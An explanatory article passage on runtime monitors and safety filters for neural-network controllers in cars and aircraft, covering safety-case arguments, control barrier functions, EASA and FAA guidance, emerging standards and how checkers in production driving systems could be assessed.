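| The monitor hands over before the car leaves the recoverable set | Proof of the takeover rule, and measurements of computing time | A check that finishes late |
| Every network command passes through the monitor | Separation of the two programs, and tests with deliberate faults | A maintenance mode that bypasses the monitor |
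| Braking does not cause a worse accident | Hazard analysis and records of earlier incidents | A lorry close behind |

The network's accuracy does not appear in the table, but it would if the monitor measured distance with a camera network instead of a radar.

The top claim is also less certain than any of the claims below it. If an assessor is 99 percent sure of each of those five claims, the probability that all five hold could be as low as 95 percent.

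The evidence for the last row deserves more attention than it usually gets. Bloomfield and Rushby write that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. They attribute all the failures to requirements that did not deal with every hazard. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, on which an automatic system called MCAS could push the nose down. The designers had not dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a fault in a single sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and two aircraft crashed. MCAS was conventional software, with no neural network, and it had the authority to move the controls against the pilots' wishes. An override has similar authority over a network.

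A safety case can also expose faults that are obvious once someone writes the claim down. In the Uber car that crashed in Tempe, Volvo's emergency braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Anyone who had to give evidence that the braking system was active during automated driving would have found that it was off.

### A neural flight controller behind a safety filter

*Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) presents part of a case for trusting an aircraft flown by a neural network. The US military uses the criteria in the handbook MIL-HDBK-516C to judge whether an aircraft is fit to fly. These criteria implicitly assume that engineers can verify the control function directly, as they can for a simple linear controller. Direct verification is impractical for a complex network, and testing instead could take hundreds of billions of hours.

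Putting a safety filter behind the network changes what engineers have to verify. Normally, they verify properties of the controller and the aircraft, and conclude that the aircraft is safe. With the filter, they have to verify the filter too, but they can rely on simpler properties of the controller and the aircraft.

Rowanhill and colleagues examined two sections of the handbook and found two criteria that a complex network could hardly meet by the usual methods. One requires a plan for verifying every function of the system, which the argument from the filter can fully meet. The other requires an evaluation showing that the software does not contribute to hazards, which the argument can meet only for the hazards that the filter prevents. For example, a filter that keeps the aircraft away from other aircraft does not stop the network from using up the fuel.

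The argument runs as follows:

1. Every command from the network passes through the filter.
2. The filter outputs only commands that satisfy the safety constraints.
3. It can do this because a proven algorithm finds such a command in time, provided that the aircraft satisfies the constraints now.
4. Engineers have derived a correct control barrier function for each constraint, using adequate models of the aircraft and its surroundings.
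5. The filter can satisfy all the constraints at once.

The fifth step is easy to overlook. When the braking car has no spare distance left at 20 m/s, its filter requires braking at 4.4 m/s² or more. Suppose a designer adds a second constraint that limits braking to 3 m/s² to protect a car close behind. Each constraint is reasonable, but no command satisfies both. The mathematical analysis has to show that the system never reaches a state where its constraints conflict like this.

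The argument requires 51 pieces of evidence by the researchers' count. The largest group is 11 proofs and mathematical analyses. Others include analyses of requirements, simulation results and expert reviews. None of the categories concerns the network's accuracy. Simulations of the complete system, including the network, support the argument, but Rowanhill and colleagues say the simulations cannot establish the claim.

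This shows in detail that the reply to the original argument can take a form regulators recognise. But it concerns an abstract design, not an aircraft submitted for approval, and the researchers did not have time to analyse other important sections, including those on control behaviour. They also classed every function except the recorder's as safety-critical, so even with the filter, the network was still subject to ordinary software discipline. The guarantee holds only while the filter has uninterrupted control.

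Test planners have been even more cautious. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a planned flight in which a network would steer an aircraft into formation with a piloted one. A runtime-assurance system would prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside a set area. A safety pilot could also take control at any time, and automatic limits would confine the test to part of the aircraft's normal range of flight. Work on real aircraft has continued with *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), which is about control barrier functions on the VISTA F-16, an experimental jet.

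### What aviation regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for evidence about both the network and the system around it. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, introduces "learning assurance", which is planned work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the trained component performs as required on new data and in all foreseeable conditions. EASA accepts that developers may not always be able to understand how the network works well enough, and has a separate set of measures for the risk that remains.

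EASA limits where networks may be used. Aviation engineers give each item of software or hardware an assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it would not affect safety. For now, EASA will not accept networks trained on labelled examples at level A or B. It will accept networks trained without labels only at level D.

Engineers can normally give a component a lower level if an independent component, such as an override, protects the aircraft from its failures. EASA does not allow such reductions for items within a machine-learning component. As written, the rule keeps a level A network at level A however good its override is, and EASA will not accept a network at that level. This is close to the opposite of what Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. EASA attributes the restriction to limited experience and says it will revisit it.

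EASA treats AI tools used on the ground differently. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says that a tool may not need qualification if its outputs are "fully and independently verified". If people rely on the output without such a check, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. Full verification makes an AI tool safe to use because, as with the sorted list, there is time to check the whole output before anyone uses it.

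These documents are guidance, and binding rules have yet to come. The EU's AI Act leaves civil aviation and motor vehicles mainly to sector-specific laws (Mondaq, *EU AI Act News*, 2026). For aviation, EASA published a proposal on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September Ryan reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) that the agency was moving towards domain-specific requirements.

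In June 2026, EASA released a proposed Issue 03 of its guidance, open for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, which EASA had postponed in the earlier issue, and systems that a person supervises remotely or not at all. In September, EASA still described it as a proposal.

The technical standard meant to accompany such rules is late. SAE International, an engineering society, and EUROCAE, a European body for aviation standards, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write it. The standard, designated both ARP6983 and ED-324, covers the development and assurance of aircraft systems that contain machine learning. EUROCAE released a draft for comment in August 2025. At that time, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page has since listed the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. A separate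 document on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027, so guidance specific to networks trained by trial and error, such as the flight controllers, will take longer.

The US FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance separates AI that finishes learning before it enters service from AI that continues to learn in operation. The distinction matters because test results for an override may no longer hold once the network changes. The roadmap is a plan for developing assurance methods and does not certify anything. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes the FAA and EASA as still developing guidance to adapt existing standards to AI.

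*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) proposes removing a network's errors to meet EASA's objectives. It starts with a network that compresses a large table, as the early collision-avoidance networks did. The developers run the network on every entry and store the ones it gets wrong in a smaller table. In operation, the system checks the smaller table first and uses the network only if it finds no match. A less accurate network requires more entries in the smaller table but doesn't make the system less safe. If the original table has a million entries and the network is wrong on 2 percent of them, the smaller table needs 20,000 entries.

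With such a table, the error bound is no longer unknown, because the error on every listed input is zero. But the method requires a correct answer for every input, so it doesn't work for a network that reads camera images. It also reproduces any mistakes in the original table.

### Standards for road vehicles

Road-vehicle standards focus more on the safety argument than on a particular design. UL 4600 requires evidence and reasoning for each safety claim, but developers can rely on a guard, on tests of the network, or on both. Workshop slides from ELISA (2026), a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, list ISO/PAS 8800:2024, on AI and safety in road vehicles, and ISO 22440, on AI and functional safety in general. ISO 22440 was still a draft in June 2026.

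Bloomfield and Rushby mention another approach, "safety of the intended functionality". Unlike traditional functional safety, which looks mainly for faults, it deals with harm from a system that works as built but is not good enough for the situation, such as a camera network that misses a pedestrian in low sun. Together with the definition of the operating domain, this approach helps mark out the region in which the car can drive safely. A guard can then enforce the boundary, as far as its sensors can detect it.

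### Checkers in production cars

Two production driving systems already combine a learned planner with a checker or a second set of driving software. In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, NVIDIA's software runs an end-to-end network, which turns sensor data into a planned path, in parallel with a conventionally engineered safety stack. In Waymo's driverless taxis, a separate onboard layer validates the learned planner's paths.

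The crash record of such a car does not show how reliable its checker is. Suppose two cars each crash once in a million km. The first has a planner that proposes a dangerous path every 1,000 km and a checker that misses one in 1,000 of them. The second has a planner that proposes a dangerous path every 500,000 km and a checker that misses half of them. Only the first car's safety comes mainly from its checker. If an update made the second planner as bad as the first, the second car would crash every 2,000 km.

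To tell the two apart, an outsider would need to know how many dangerous paths the checker received and how many it stopped. If it stopped all of 3,000 dangerous paths, the 3/n rule would support a miss rate below one in 1,000. Good planners produce so few dangerous paths that collecting that many on the road could take years. A company could test the checker within days by feeding it deliberately bad paths in simulation, but those paths may be easier to recognise than the mistakes its planner makes.

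Such a test also leaves out perception failures that affect both the planner and the checker if the simulator gives the checker the true positions of all road users. In the car, the checker may get those positions from the same network that the planner uses.
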